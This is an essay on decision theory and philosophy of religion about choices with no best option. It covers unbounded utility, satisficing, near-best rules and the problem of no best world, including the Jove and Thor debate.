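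Besides McGee's bets, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give another reason to want an upper limit on utility. A commenter on *The Number Choosing Game*, hairyfigment, argued that casebash's scenario contradicts these axioms because it allows gambles like the St Petersburg game. The axioms do conflict with unlimited utility if they apply to infinite gambles. One unit of utility is better than nothing and worse than playing the St Petersburg game, so the continuity axiom requires some chance of playing to be as good as one unit. But any chance of playing, however small, has infinite expected utility.

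This doesn't make the number game contradictory, because its rules don't mention gambles. casebash replied that the version of the game capped below 100 avoids the problem of infinite expectations in any case.

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a proof that makes the conflict more general. A version of it uses the coin game. Suppose an agent always prefers triple or nothing to keeping what she has, however much that is. Consider a gamble that pays 3 with probability 1/2, 9 with probability 1/4, 27 with probability 1/8, and so on. Replacing each prize with a triple-or-nothing toss improves every prize, so by the Countable Sure Thing Principle it improves the gamble.

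But the new gamble still pays 9 with probability 1/4, 27 with probability 1/8, and so on. The only change is that a 1/2 chance of 3 has become a 1/2 chance of nothing, so the new gamble is worse, which is a contradiction. The proof never calculates an infinite expected utility, so the agent can't avoid the contradiction by calculating expected utility differently. She must either give up the principle for infinite lists or refuse triple or nothing at some point.

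Russell and Isaacs think the principle is as well supported for infinite lists as for finite ones. People often learn the answers to questions with infinitely many possible answers, and it seems equally foolish to let that information lead them into a certain loss. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that an agent who can't control her later choices may suffer similar losses without being irrational. But as Russell and Isaacs point out, this argument doesn't depend on infinity, so it would also undermine the usual defence of Savage's finite principle.

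Their argument also differs from the excuse that every option has a better one. Eve can fairly give that excuse, because she could have done better whichever pieces she took, but Lin can't. Staying at home was better than what Lin did, and nothing was certain to be better than staying at home.

Russell and Isaacs's principle, which requires every gamble to have a value that some possible outcome could have, doesn't rule out all infinite utilities. An agent might satisfy it by putting an upper limit on the value of earthly goods while considering Heaven infinitely better than all of them. But she would violate it if the values she gave to an endless series of finite goods, like Lin's dollars, grew without limit.

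### The case against a limit

Arntzenius and colleagues reply with the example of Methuselah, whose preferences seem perfectly coherent. For any chance above zero, however small, he would prefer that chance of living enough extra years to a guaranteed dollar. If the chance is *p*, those years must be worth more than 1/*p* times as much to him as the dollar. Since *p* can be as small as we like, his utilities have no upper limit. His preferences may be unusual, but it is hard to say what mistake he has made.

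They also argue that McGee's bets would cause trouble even if everyone's utilities were limited. Bet 2 risks $4 to win $9. Divide it among four people, and each risks $1 to win $2.25. If we divide every bet this way, nobody risks more than $1, and each bet remains favourable even to people with limited utilities. The person who offers the bets still makes $1 for certain. The odd result therefore needs an unlimited supply of money and people, but it doesn't need anyone's utility to be unlimited. A simpler example has no coin. In an endless line of friends, friend 1 gives $1 to friend 0, friend 2 gives $2 to friend 1, friend 3 gives $3 to friend 2, and so on. Everyone gains $1.

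This weakens McGee's argument, but it doesn't answer Christiano's, which concerns the preferences of a single agent.

Limiting utility also has a drawback. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe someone on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. She may swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by another 0.1% of its current value. Each swap looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of living for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, and will almost certainly die at once.

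If her utility has no upper limit and the prizes grow fast enough, she should accept every swap, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. If her utility has a limit, she must refuse at some point, which they call timid. Once a prize is worth more than 99.9% of the limit, no larger prize can make up for losing a thousandth of her chance of winning, even one that lasts a trillion times longer. The remaining possibility is to accept every swap but still prefer the original ticket to the final one, which violates transitivity.

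Yudkowsky had made the complaint about timidity in his reply to Krishnaswami. If utility has a limit, he said, an agent would at some point prefer a 50% chance of a decillion units of fun to a 49.99% chance of 3↑↑↑3 units, a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high. He called this "simply stupid". But someone who removes the limit to avoid this preference has to either accept the 50,000 swaps or give up transitivity. Neither side's theory agrees with ordinary judgement in every case.

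### What a limit can and can't repair

An upper limit gives the coin game a best plan. If no outcome can be worth more than *M*, a plan to toss *n* times has an expected utility of at most *M*/2<sup>*n*</sup>. This eventually falls below 100, so only finitely many plans are worth considering, and one of them is best. With a limit of a million, for instance, the player should stop after eight heads, for an expected utility of about 2,563. Aiming for nine would be worth only about 1,953, because the ninth head would not triple her total.

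McGee's bets have a best option for the same reason. If winnings above $1,000 were worth nothing extra, taking the first eight bets would be better than taking the first nine. More generally, if utility has both an upper and a lower limit, unlikely results can contribute only a little to expected utility, so the expected utility of a set of bets changes continuously as the set changes. Since the possible sets also form a compact collection, as Eve's plans did, one of them is best.

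Utility in the game below 100 has an upper limit, yet the player still has no best option. An upper limit guarantees the hindsight condition, but it doesn't guarantee that any option reaches the least upper bound. It also doesn't guarantee the waiting condition, so Yudkowsky's daily offers are still a problem even when utility is limited.

If utility has an upper limit, a player in the original number game could name a number so large that nobody could provide the promised utility. The organiser could offer days of life instead. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if a longer life is always better, there is no best finite number of days to ask for, even when the utility of those days has an upper limit.

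## What should an agent choose when every option can be bettered?

Someone who must ask for a number of days of life, and may ask for any finite number, has no best option, because a larger number is always better. It seems obvious that she shouldn't take an option when she knows she could just as easily have a better one, and that there must be something she can rationally do. But she could just as easily have a better option than any she picks, so these two principles can't both hold. Vallentyne and Rubio find the same pattern in many puzzles about infinite options, where standard rules, such as maximising, conflict with other principles that look just as plausible.

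Philosophers have given roughly four answers. Some say that every option is irrational, and others that any option is permissible. A third group says that an option is permissible if it is good enough, and a fourth that the agent should choose a near-best option where there is one.

### Every option is irrational

A rational dilemma is a choice in which every option is irrational. Michael Slote argued that such dilemmas are possible in the fifth chapter of *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). Roy Sorensen went further in *Originless Sin* (2006). According to Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing*, Sorensen held that when there is no best option, whatever the agent chooses is irrational.

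The case for this view starts with a choice between 999 and a million units of utility. Someone who takes 999 is plainly irrational. If she can also name any other number, she has more ways to do better than 999 but no new reason to choose it.

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, proposes a condition that seems to lead to the same verdict. He says a choice is rational only if the agent did not recognise clearly better reasons for choosing an alternative. A player who names *n* knows that *n* + 1 pays more and costs nothing extra, so she fails this condition whatever she names. Schmidtz doesn't draw that conclusion, and thinks the owner of the EverBetter Wine can rationally drink it.

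Calling every option irrational doesn't help the player choose, since naming 1, naming a billion and saying nothing all count as equally irrational. We could add that some choices are less irrational than others, so that naming a billion is less irrational than naming 1. But then no choice is the least irrational, and a player who wants to be as little irrational as possible faces the same problem again. She has to answer the organiser whether or not she is at fault for a failure she can't avoid.

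Slote's position is less clear than the word "dilemma" suggests. Tucker lists part of the same book among works that take the opposite side and allow a rational agent to settle for some arbitrarily high level of well-being. The two descriptions would be consistent if the dilemma arose only for people who insist on having the best.

### Any option is permissible

If every option has a better one, perhaps that can't count against any option in particular. The player would then be free to name whatever she likes.

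*Optimization and Beyond* defends a rule like this for circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. Each option is worse than one of the others, and the paper argues that she may treat all three as equally good and pick any of them. But in a circle, a series of improvements leads from any option to any other. In the number game, improvements lead from 1 to a billion but never back, so there is no similar reason to treat those two numbers as equally good.

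Schmidtz offers a different defence of picking. The owner of the EverBetter Wine might set himself a deadline at the end of the year and then choose New Year's Eve as the obvious date. He can't justify choosing that date over the following day. But "picking something or other" is better than putting off the choice for ever, and those are his only two options when he looks at his life as a whole.

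This is a good reason to name some number rather than none, but not to name a billion rather than 1. We can also divide the options into ranges. Picking a number above a million is better than picking a smaller one, and picking a number above a billion is better still. If Schmidtz's argument shows that the player should pick a number, the same kind of argument shows that she should pick from higher and higher ranges, without end.

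casebash attacks the permissive view in a follow-up post, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*. If stopping at an arbitrary point is all that rationality requires, an agent who stops at 999 is perfectly rational, although she would be irrational to take 999 over a million. An agent who stops at 1 is perfectly rational too. casebash then supposes that the player loses a million units before the game begins. If she names 1, she ends up 999,999 units worse off than she was before the loss, which casebash describes as a horrible fate, and she could have escaped it by naming a larger number.

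In another version, the number measures how much suffering the player relieves. After she answers, the organiser takes her to a planet whose inhabitants are being tortured and tells her that adding another million would have saved them. It is hard to tell these people that any answer was as good as any other.

In *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, Muñoz describes a similar problem for moral theories and credits it to Blake Barley. A person must set a "Deontic Dial" to a number from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 or 1 causes a disaster, and between those two, a higher setting is always better. No setting is best, so if her only duty is to choose the best option, she has no duty here, not even to avoid the disaster.

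A defender of free choice could make an exception for the two disastrous settings, but would also need one for the player in debt, since some of the numbers she could name would leave her in misery. If we rule out options for being too bad, we need some idea of which ones are good enough.

### An option is permissible if it is good enough

Satisficing means choosing an option because it is good enough, even though a better one is available. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea to describe how people with limited time and reasoning power make decisions. In Schmidtz's example, a satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough, while an optimiser keeps looking until the end of the line or until more looking no longer seems worth the trouble.

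Satisficing is easy to defend when finding a better option takes time or effort. Someone selling a house may sensibly accept a satisfactory offer because waiting for a higher one would take time and might fail. But suppose she receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same moment, and prefers the larger. Schmidtz points out that both offers are satisfactory, so that can't be a reason to take the smaller one. The number game resembles this second case, because the player already knows all her options and can take any of them without delay, effort or risk.

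Tucker replies that a person can accept less than she could have had without being content with less. Suppose a genie offers someone any level of well-being she likes. She may want as much as possible and still settle for some very high level, because there is no highest one. Tucker reports that many philosophers, including Pollock and Schmidtz, find it obvious that this can be rational. He distinguishes her from someone who aims at a merely good enough amount for its own sake, an attitude he says nobody has yet given a good argument for. But the lack of a highest level only explains why the agent must stop somewhere. It applies equally to someone who settles for a low level, so she needs some other reason to choose a high one.

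Theologians face the same question about a God who can always create a better world. Kraay (2013), in *Can God Satisfice?*, observes that, according to several replies to arguments for atheism, God can't, or needn't, bring about the best outcome, but can and must bring about one that is good enough.

#### Ends without sharp boundaries

Most defences of satisficing appeal to human limitations. Tenenbaum's *Acting and satisficing* argues that satisficing is sometimes right even for a perfectly rational agent with unlimited time to calculate. His example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon but also enjoys singing. One more second of singing never makes a noticeable difference to her training, so at each moment she may prefer to go on singing. But if she always does, she will never be fit enough to run, which she considers unacceptable.

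Mary can't solve this by singing for as long as she can while still training enough. There may be no exact second when it becomes too late to train, and if there is one, she can't know when it comes. Tenenbaum concludes that she succeeds if she does enough singing and enough training, where "enough" has no precise boundary. He thinks it would be a mistake to give it one.

This is a persuasive account of many ordinary aims. Someone who wants to drink a superb bottle of wine one day can achieve that aim by drinking it on any of many dates. But the account doesn't settle what the player in the number game should do. Her utilities already reflect all her aims, and she definitely prefers each number to the one below. Tenenbaum grants, at least for the sake of argument, that an agent with a complete preference ordering should maximise utility. His argument therefore suggests that many real agents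 are not in the number game, because their aims don't completely rank their options.

#### Categories

Chrisoula Andreou's *Choosing Well* (2023) offers a rule for agents who prefer each step to the last. Budolfson's *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (2024) explains the rule using a puzzle by Warren Quinn. A man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. But setting 1,000 is agony, and he would much rather be at 0 without the money.

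Andreou accepts that these circular preferences can be rational. She adds that the man sorts his options into categories, such as terrible or fantastic, and that he must not choose from a lower category when he could choose from a higher one. He should therefore stop somewhere in the fantastic range, even though he would prefer the next setting.

Budolfson describes how a defender of standard theory could reply. Extra money becomes less valuable as the man gets richer, so at some setting another $10,000 is no longer worth the extra pain. That setting is best, and the categories merely reflect how the other settings compare with it. This reply may work for the device, but the number game has no best option for the categories to reflect.

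Andreou's rule forbids choosing from a lower category when a better one is available. The player might sort her possible futures into miserable, tolerable and wonderful, and name any number that makes her future wonderful. This rules out 1 for the player in debt. But someone could divide the wonderful futures again, into those that last a million years and those that last a billion. If every category has a better one, the rule forbids every choice. Andreou applies her rule only to the most relevant categories, so she could refuse to divide them further, but she would then have to explain what makes a category relevant.

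#### Where should the threshold be?

casebash complains that nobody can say objectively what a "reasonably large" number is. *Optimization and Beyond* agrees that there is no non-arbitrary way to fix a threshold. This alone isn't a decisive objection, because a vague word can still have clear cases. Nobody knows exactly how many hairs make a man bald, but some men are bald.

If the rule is to name at least 1,000, the player who starts in debt can obey it and still be miserable. The threshold therefore has to apply to her situation at the end of the game. It should also describe that situation, for instance as a long and healthy life, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary and a number such as 1,000 means nothing on its own.

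A threshold of this kind prevents misery, but the player can always raise it without giving anything up. A player who accepts a long and healthy life as good enough could have had a million more years. A player who sets the threshold at the longer life does better in the game, but her choice counts as no better under the rule.

Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, raises a related problem for the theory that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. He argues that every version of the theory lets people bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a machine is about to name a billion for a player, who can press a button to make it name a million instead. If a million is good enough, the theory permits her to press the button, although this only reduces her payoff.

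Sometimes no option is even good enough. For example, a prisoner might have to choose her own sentence, which can be any length over ten years, when she considers anything over nine years unacceptable. She could always choose a shorter sentence, but never an acceptable one, so a rule that requires a best or good enough option permits none of her choices.

### Choosing a near-best option

The prisoner should choose a sentence such as ten years and one second. This is a near-best option, meaning that its utility is within a small margin of the least upper bound. To choose this way, she has to decide only how small a difference is worth ignoring, not which sentences are acceptable.

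We can describe the margin in a way that doesn't depend on the utility scale. Suppose that utility on the Deontic Dial equals the setting, except that the disaster at 0 or 1 has a utility of 0. A person who chooses 0.999 is within 0.001 of the least upper bound. Higher settings below 1 are better, but none is worth a 1 in 1,000 risk of the disaster. With that risk, the expected utility of any setting *s* below 1 would be 0.999 × *s*, which is less than 0.999.

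The margin is still arbitrary, since she could have chosen 0.9999. But she knows that she gives up less than 0.001 by choosing arbitrarily, whereas a player who sets an arbitrary threshold in the original number game can give up any amount.

A reader of casebash's follow-up post suggested a more realistic case that works the same way. Someone finds a perfect counterfeiting machine and must decide how much money to print. Printing more gives him a larger share of the country's buying power, but never all of it. If everyone else has £1 million between them, printing £99 million gives him 99% of the money and printing £999 million gives him 99.9%. No amount is the best one to print, but he soon gains little by printing more.

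Small shortfalls can add up over many choices. A person who accepts a shortfall of 0.001 in each of a million separate choices may lose 1,000 units. If the losses simply add, she can prevent this by accepting at most 0.0005 in the first choice and halving that limit for each later one, which keeps the total below 0.001 however many choices she makes. This doesn't save Eve, whose disaster comes from taking infinitely many pieces of apple rather than from an accumulation of small losses.

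The rule's main weakness is that it covers only some cases. The original number game has no near-best options, so the player still has to choose between setting a threshold, picking arbitrarily and accepting that no choice is rational.

### A conflict with consistent choice

Economists often require an agent's choices from different option sets to be consistent. Under one such requirement, Amartya Sen's property alpha, an agent who would choose an option from a set would also choose it from any subset that contains it. Similarly, the fastest runner in a school is the fastest in her own class.

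A player who satisfies property alpha and always takes the larger of two numbers cannot name any number in the original game. Suppose she names *n* when she may name any whole number. By property alpha, she would also choose *n* when the only options are *n* and *n* + 1. But she always takes the larger of two numbers, so she would choose only *n* + 1, and this contradiction arises for every *n*. The proof also applies to rules that permit several answers, because any answer they permit in the full game would have to be permissible in the pair as well.

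She must therefore give up one of the three. The table shows a rule that gives up each.

| Rule | Satisfies alpha? | Always takes the larger of two? | Names a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only a best option | Yes | Yes | No |
| In every choice, take any number above a million, or the largest if none is above a million | Yes | No | Yes |
| Take the best option if there is one, and otherwise any number above a million | No | Yes | Yes |

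Saying that every option is irrational keeps the consistency of the first rule but leaves the player with no rational answer. The second rule applies the same threshold everywhere, so it lets her take two million when the only alternative is three million. Schmidtz identified this mistake in the case of the two house offers. The third rule avoids this mistake by using a threshold only when there is no best option.

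An agent who follows a near-best rule faces the same choice. In the game of naming a number below 100, someone with a margin of 0.01 may name 99.995. She can satisfy alpha if she also allows herself to take 99.995 when the only alternative is 99.999, but she violates it if she insists on 99.999.

Property alpha may be the easiest of the three to give up. *Optimization and Beyond* notes that Robert Sugden and Sen himself have questioned whether rationality requires this kind of consistency. For example, a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake violates alpha for an intelligible reason. She takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when the large one is missing.

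The number game gives a different reason. A pair of numbers has a best option and the full set doesn't, so using a different standard for each isn't arbitrary. Andreou's principles allow this. She holds that if X is better than Y, rationality advises against choosing Y from any *finite* set that contains both. Her principle rules out taking a billion when the only alternative is a billion and one, but not naming a billion when every number is available.

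Muñoz quotes Christoph Fehige's remark that "when the best options are lacking, then so are flawless accounts of the lack." Giving up alpha, for example, causes a problem for a player who can reconsider. If the organiser kept offering her one more than she had named, she would always accept, so she would receive nothing unless she bound herself to stop.

### Paying to play

casebash's follow-up post describes some odd behaviour that results when an agent has to settle on a number. Suppose the player receives dollars, each worth one unit of utility to her, and always names 1,000. She would refuse to pay $1,500 to enter the game, although she could pay it, name 3,000 and make a profit.

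She might avoid this with a more flexible rule. If she pays *P* to enter, she names *X* + *P*, where *X* is the profit she wants. Her decision is now path-dependent, which means it depends on what happened earlier. An ordinary maximiser would ignore the entry fee once she had paid it, because it is the same whatever she does next.

The rule lets other people sell the game back to her repeatedly. Suppose *X* is 1,000 and she pays the organiser $100 to enter. She plans to name 1,100, so she sells her place to a trader for $1,101. The trader offers it back for $2,101. She accepts because she will now name 3,101 and make $1,000 profit on the purchase.

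| Step | Player's balance | Trader's balance | Number she plans to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player enters for $100 | −$100 | $0 | 1,100 |
| Sells her place for $1,101 | $1,001 | −$1,101 | – |
| Buys it back for $2,101 | −$1,100 | $1,000 | 3,101 |
| Sells it for $3,102 | $2,002 | −$2,102 | – |
| Buys it back for $4,102 | −$2,100 | $2,000 | 5,102 |

The trader makes $1,000 in each round, as in a money pump. But the player gains too, as long as she eventually plays. If she names 5,102 at the end of the table, she finishes with $3,002 instead of the $1,000 she would have made without trading. The organiser pays for both profits. She loses only if the trading never ends, because each repurchase lowers her balance by another $1,000 and she never names a number.

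She also didn't need the trader, since she could have named a larger number at the start. If she only wanted to finish with $1,000, she could have stopped after the first sale, when she had $1,001.

Other rules have stranger results. If she named twice her entry fee, her profit would equal the fee. Raising the fee by $100 would earn her another $100, so she would willingly pay someone a smaller sum to raise it. casebash also imagines a middleman who sells the right to play to any number of people, adds up the numbers they want plus a profit for himself, and asks the organiser for the total.

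These results show that the player's preferences do little to determine which number she names. She ranks every number, but her choice depends on a fee that doesn't affect the ranking. The results don't show that the rules are irrational, because she can profit by following them.

### No worst permissible option

Muñoz describes the reverse of these problems, a choice with no worst permissible option. On his "Tradeoff Dial", a person must choose a number *x* above 0 and no greater than 1. She will suffer *x* days of serious pain, and a stranger called Ingrid will be spared 2*x* days of even worse pain. Setting the dial to 1 does the most good. But Muñoz thinks she has a right not to suffer for Ingrid's sake, so every setting is permissible. No setting is the worst, because there is no smallest number above 0.

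This is a problem for the idea of a supererogatory act, one that goes beyond the call of duty. Philosophers often define such an act as one that is permissible but incompatible with doing the moral minimum. Here no setting is the minimum, and if we say instead that the minimum is to choose any setting above 0, every such setting is compatible with it. On either reading, nothing she does is supererogatory, even if she accepts a whole day of pain for a stranger.

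On another common definition, an act is supererogatory if it is permissible and better than some permissible alternative. Every setting is then supererogatory, because she could always have chosen a lower one. Muñoz prefers this verdict but admits that it is somewhat paradoxical. A person who turns the dial down from 0.5 to 0.00000001 to be more selfish still does more than her duty. Muñoz leaves open how she can deserve credit for this when she would have done more than her duty at any setting.

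A person who wants to suffer as little as the dial allows has no best setting, like the player who receives 1 − *r*.

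## Does a missing best option show that no agent is perfectly rational?

Whichever rule a player follows in the number game, she could have named a larger number. In *The Number Choosing Game*, casebash moves from this fact to a conclusion about the player herself. An agent who names *x* + 1 is more rational than one who names *x* and behaves identically everywhere else, so no agent is perfectly rational. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

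1. Whatever number the player names, another would have given her more utility.
2. If she could have got a better result, she could have acted more rationally.
3. If she could have acted more rationally, she could have been a more rational agent.

It follows that she could have been more rational whatever she named, so no possible player is unsurpassable.

The first premise is a rule of the game. The second is false in general, because a walker who foolishly leaves her umbrella at home may be lucky and stay dry. But in this game the player knows exactly what result each number gives, so luck can't make a worse choice turn out better. The third premise needs care, since one poor choice doesn't make a careful person less rational overall than a reckless one who happens to choose well. casebash avoids this problem by comparing agents who differ only in the number game.

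One reader, polymathwannabe, pointed out that a neighbour's greater happiness doesn't mean he has beaten the player. casebash agreed that the relevant comparison is with how the player herself would have done if she had chosen her neighbour's number.

### The problem of no best world

Philosophers of religion have argued about these premises for decades. Leibniz held that exactly one possible world (a complete way that everything could have been) is the best, and that God would create no other. Critics replied that our world, with all its horrors, is surely not the best. Some philosophers, following Aquinas, answered that there is no best world because for every world there is a better one, so nobody can fault God for not creating the best.

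But this answer leads to a different argument against God's existence, which Kraay sets out in *The Problem of No Best World* (2010). The argument applies the three premises above to God choosing a world instead of a player choosing a number. The premises then conflict with a fourth claim, that there could be a being who is essentially unsurpassable in power, knowledge, goodness and rationality. If God could always have created a better world, and better results make for better actions and better agents, then God could always have been better.

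The argument covers rationality as well as morality, because Kraay's premise is that the action could have been "morally or rationally" better. William Rowe, who did most to develop the argument, wrote only about moral goodness. He also used a single principle to get directly from a better world to a better creator. Kraay splits that principle in two in *Theistic Replies to the A Priori Argument for Atheism* (2005), because some critics deny that a better result means a better action and others deny that a better action means a better agent.

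This argument differs from the problem of evil because it would apply even if every possible world were free of suffering, and because its conclusion is that an unsurpassable God is impossible, not merely unlikely. Similarly, the argument applies to a player in the number game even if nothing bad happens to her.

When four claims can't all be true, logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up. Kraay allows that a theist with a good independent argument that God is possible could keep that claim and reject one of the premises. It is hard to see what would support the same move by a defender of perfect rationality, who might insist that a perfectly rational agent could obviously play the number game. People are used to imagining such agents mainly because they are used to choices that have a best option.

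Bruce Langtry defends God by arguing that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being can't act more rationally than it does, so creating a better world would not have been more rational. According to Kraay, Langtry assumes that such a being is possible, which is the point in dispute. It would be equally circular to argue that a perfectly rational player can't choose badly, so whatever she names must be a perfectly rational choice.

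Another critic, Brian Leftow, argues that a world may turn out worse than it could have been because of what free people do in it, which God doesn't control. Kraay answers that people's free actions are not part of the result of God's action. Whoever is right about God, the objection doesn't apply to the number game, because the player controls the whole result.

Kraay suggests that a theist who accepts the argument could still claim a weaker kind of perfection for God. God would be *unsurpassed*, meaning that nobody who exists is better, even though God himself could have been better. By this standard, a player who names 1,000 is unsurpassed if nobody else names more than 100. But she would no longer be unsurpassed if someone else named 1,001, even if her own choice and reasons stayed the same.

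### Jove, Juno and Thor

*How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1994) presents the best-known attempt to block the argument. In its story, Jove is good, all-powerful and all-knowing, and sees that for every world he could create there is a better one. He first rules out the unacceptable worlds, such as those where some people's lives are not worth living. He then numbers the rest from 1 upwards in order of goodness and builds a device that picks a number at random. The device picks 777, so he creates world 777.

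The Howard-Snyders ask how anyone in Jove's position could have shown herself to be better than he is. Creating nothing would not show this, since an acceptable world is better than an empty one. Juno creates a better world than Jove, but only because her identical device happens to pick 999. The Howard-Snyders point out that Mother Teresa would not have been a worse person if she had died in 1990 and so cared for fewer people.

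Thor sees that world 888 is better than world 777 and deliberately creates 888, without using a device. The better world can't by itself make Thor better than Jove, because Juno's world is better still and she is only Jove's equal. Thor might be better because he acted for a good reason, but if his reason is that one shouldn't create a world when there is a better one, it also rules out 888 and every other world. Jove noticed this, which is why he stopped comparing worlds and built the device.

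Near the end of the paper, the Howard-Snyders admit that their argument doesn't need the device. Jove could have created world 777 without using it, and this would not have reflected badly on him either. In their view, every choice from the acceptable worlds reflects equally well on the chooser.

This admission helps them, because the device has problems of its own. In a later paper on the story, Yu mentions Jeremy Gwiazda's argument that Jove is better than Thor because a random number is almost certain to be larger than 888. The claim about random numbers would be true if every number were equally likely, which requires infinitesimal chances like those the archangel Gabriel gave to planets, but it can easily be false with an ordinary random method. If Jove tossed a coin until it landed heads and created world 2<sup>*k*</sup> after *k* tosses, he would have only a 1 in 512 chance of beating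 Thor.

Yu also mentions Freya, a less powerful being whom Stephen Grover added to the example. She creates the best world she can, which is world 1,000. If a perfectly rational agent must take a best option, Freya's choice meets the standard and Jove's doesn't, although the only relevant difference is that Jove has more options. By the same definition, a player in the number game who is limited to 1,000 can choose perfectly, but she would lose this ability if the organiser lifted the limit.

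#### Rowe's higher standard

Rowe replied that Thor is better than Jove because Thor has a higher standard and would not settle for world 777, which Jove was willing to accept. In Rowe's later version, Thor also uses a random device, but only after rejecting worlds 1 to 800 as not good enough. Jove and Thor then differ only in which worlds they will accept.

Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996) answer, in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, that Thor either has a reason for drawing the line where he does or has none. His reason can't be that the worlds above the line are better than those below it, because that is true of every line, so he would have to keep raising it forever. It could be a principle such as "no pointless suffering". But there may be only finitely many such principles, and if so, we can suppose that Jove already follows the most demanding one. If Thor has no reason, his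 line is as arbitrary as Jove's choice of a world.

Edward Wierenga defended Jove differently, by suggesting that there may be no least acceptable world, just as there may be no shortest acceptable lifespan. Jove and Thor would then each reject infinitely many acceptable worlds, and neither would have a better basis for his cutoff. Kraay (2006), in *God and the Hypothesis of No Prime Worlds*, replies that this answers the comparison with Thor, but if Jove's own standard has no basis, it is hard to see why we should call him unsurpassable.

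#### A device that adds one

Kraay has another objection, which works even if Jove uses the highest possible standard. Someone else could use Jove's device, add one to the result and create that world. *Can God Choose a World at Random?* (Kraay 2008) argues that this second device is just as random as the first and always picks a better world, and that a third that adds two would be better still. A player who names a number at random can improve her method in the same way. Kraay concludes that God could defensibly choose at random only if exactly one random method were available, which he considers extremely implausible.

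The Howard-Snyders had already considered that there might be no best device. They denied that this would count against Jove, who could pick a device arbitrarily rather than create nothing. They also imagined Jac, who discards some of the worse acceptable worlds before using the device. If he has a good enough reason to do this once, he has a good enough reason to do it again, so he never creates anything. The same reasoning applies to adding one to a number before choosing it.

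So both sides can accept that for every randomising device there is a better one. They disagree about whether using a device when a better one exists makes the agent any worse, just as they disagreed about creating a world when a better one exists. Kraay's device shows that randomising doesn't avoid the original problem, but someone who thinks Jove did nothing wrong in creating world 777 has no new reason to change her mind.

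#### Which standard should Jove use?

Yu (2014) argues in *The Creation of a Surpassable World* that the story depends heavily on the step where Jove sets aside the unacceptable worlds. Suppose two truck drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and one of them hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Some people think the drivers are equally to blame, and others blame the unlucky one more. Yu observes that equal blame is easier to accept if the victim was a dog, and harder if five children died. We readily excuse Jove's bad luck because even world 1 is pleasant. If his device had picked a world of misery, the excuse that he had no control over the result would be much less convincing.

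Jove therefore needs a standard. Goodness comes in degrees, so there is no best world, and Yu argues that there is no highest standard for the same reason. Jove could never use the device to choose a standard at random, because he would first need a second standard to exclude the bad ones, then a third to choose the second, and so on.

This conclusion is too strong. "Every life is worth living" is an all-or-nothing standard, but there can still be no best world, because a world that meets the standard could always contain more such lives. Yu replies that if an all-or-nothing property can settle which worlds are acceptable, it can also rank them, and a world that has it might then be unsurpassable. But that follows only if nothing else makes one world better than another. Jove could also stop the regress by picking a standard arbitrarily, just as the Howard-Snyders let him pick a device.

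Yu's argument is more of a threat to the number game than to the choice between worlds. Worlds differ in kind, so there may be a natural place to draw a line between them. If the options differ only in utility, any standard must set a minimum utility, and a higher minimum is always possible.

### Is it a fault to fail at the impossible?

William Hasker defends God without relying on devices or standards. His argument, which Kraay sets out in steps, applies equally well to the number game:

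- There is no largest number, so the player can't do the best she can. Everyone agrees that this is no fault of hers.
- For the same reason, she is certain to do less well than she could have done.
- A failure that is logically impossible to avoid is not a fault.
- So she is not at fault for doing less well than she could have done.

Kraay accepts the first step but thinks the second kind of failure is different. Nobody can name the largest number, because there is no such task. But if the player names 5, she could have named 6, and if she had named 6, she could have named 7. She was bound to leave some better option untaken, but she could have taken any particular one.

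There was a similar exchange in the comments on *The Number Choosing Game*. A reader called Viliam agreed that perfect rationality is impossible if it means solving problems that have no solution. casebash answered that he wasn't asking anyone to solve a problem like making a word out of the letters Q and K. He said that someone else always scores higher, and that there was "nothing stopping you from scoring the same score or higher". Viliam replied that casebash still seemed to be calling him irrational for not naming a finite number so large that he couldn't have named a larger one, which is impossible. casebash then returned to his definition, saying he was claiming only that nobody can maximise utility in a game with no maximum. Viliam accepted that.

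Rowe replies to Hasker that creating *some* world that is worse than another is unavoidable, so it isn't a defect, but creating *this* world when a better one was available is. Kraay isn't convinced, because he agrees with Hasker that if it isn't wrong to do a certain kind of thing, no particular action is wrong merely for being of that kind. He prefers to reply that some unavoidable failures aren't excusable. He imagines people who would freely do wrong at least once in any life they could lead. They can't avoid doing wrong, but their wrongdoing is still a reason to think that someone could be morally better than they are.

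Kraay also points out, following Rowe, that talk of "fault" is misleading, because the argument depends only on how agents rank. A swimmer with a broken arm is not to blame for swimming slowly, but others are still faster. If being rational is like being fast, Hasker's argument shows that the player is not to blame, but it doesn't show that no agent could be more rational.

But rationality may not be much like speed. Calling someone less rational usually means criticising how she responded to her reasons, and a criticism that applies to everyone, whatever they do, seems empty. Kraay quotes William Wainwright making this point: "a type of complaint which is always in place is never in place."

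Wainwright's principle rules out the complaint that the player could have named a larger number, but not every complaint against her. If she starts the game a million units in debt and names 1, we can complain that she has left herself in misery for no reason. We couldn't have made that complaint if she had named two million.

### Objections to the definition

Other readers of casebash's post thought the problem was how he defined perfect rationality. Dxu, the reader who compared the game to an irresistible force meeting an immovable object, alleged a contradiction in the game. Dxu also said that casebash begged the question by equating rationality with maximising utility and then describing a choice with no maximum.

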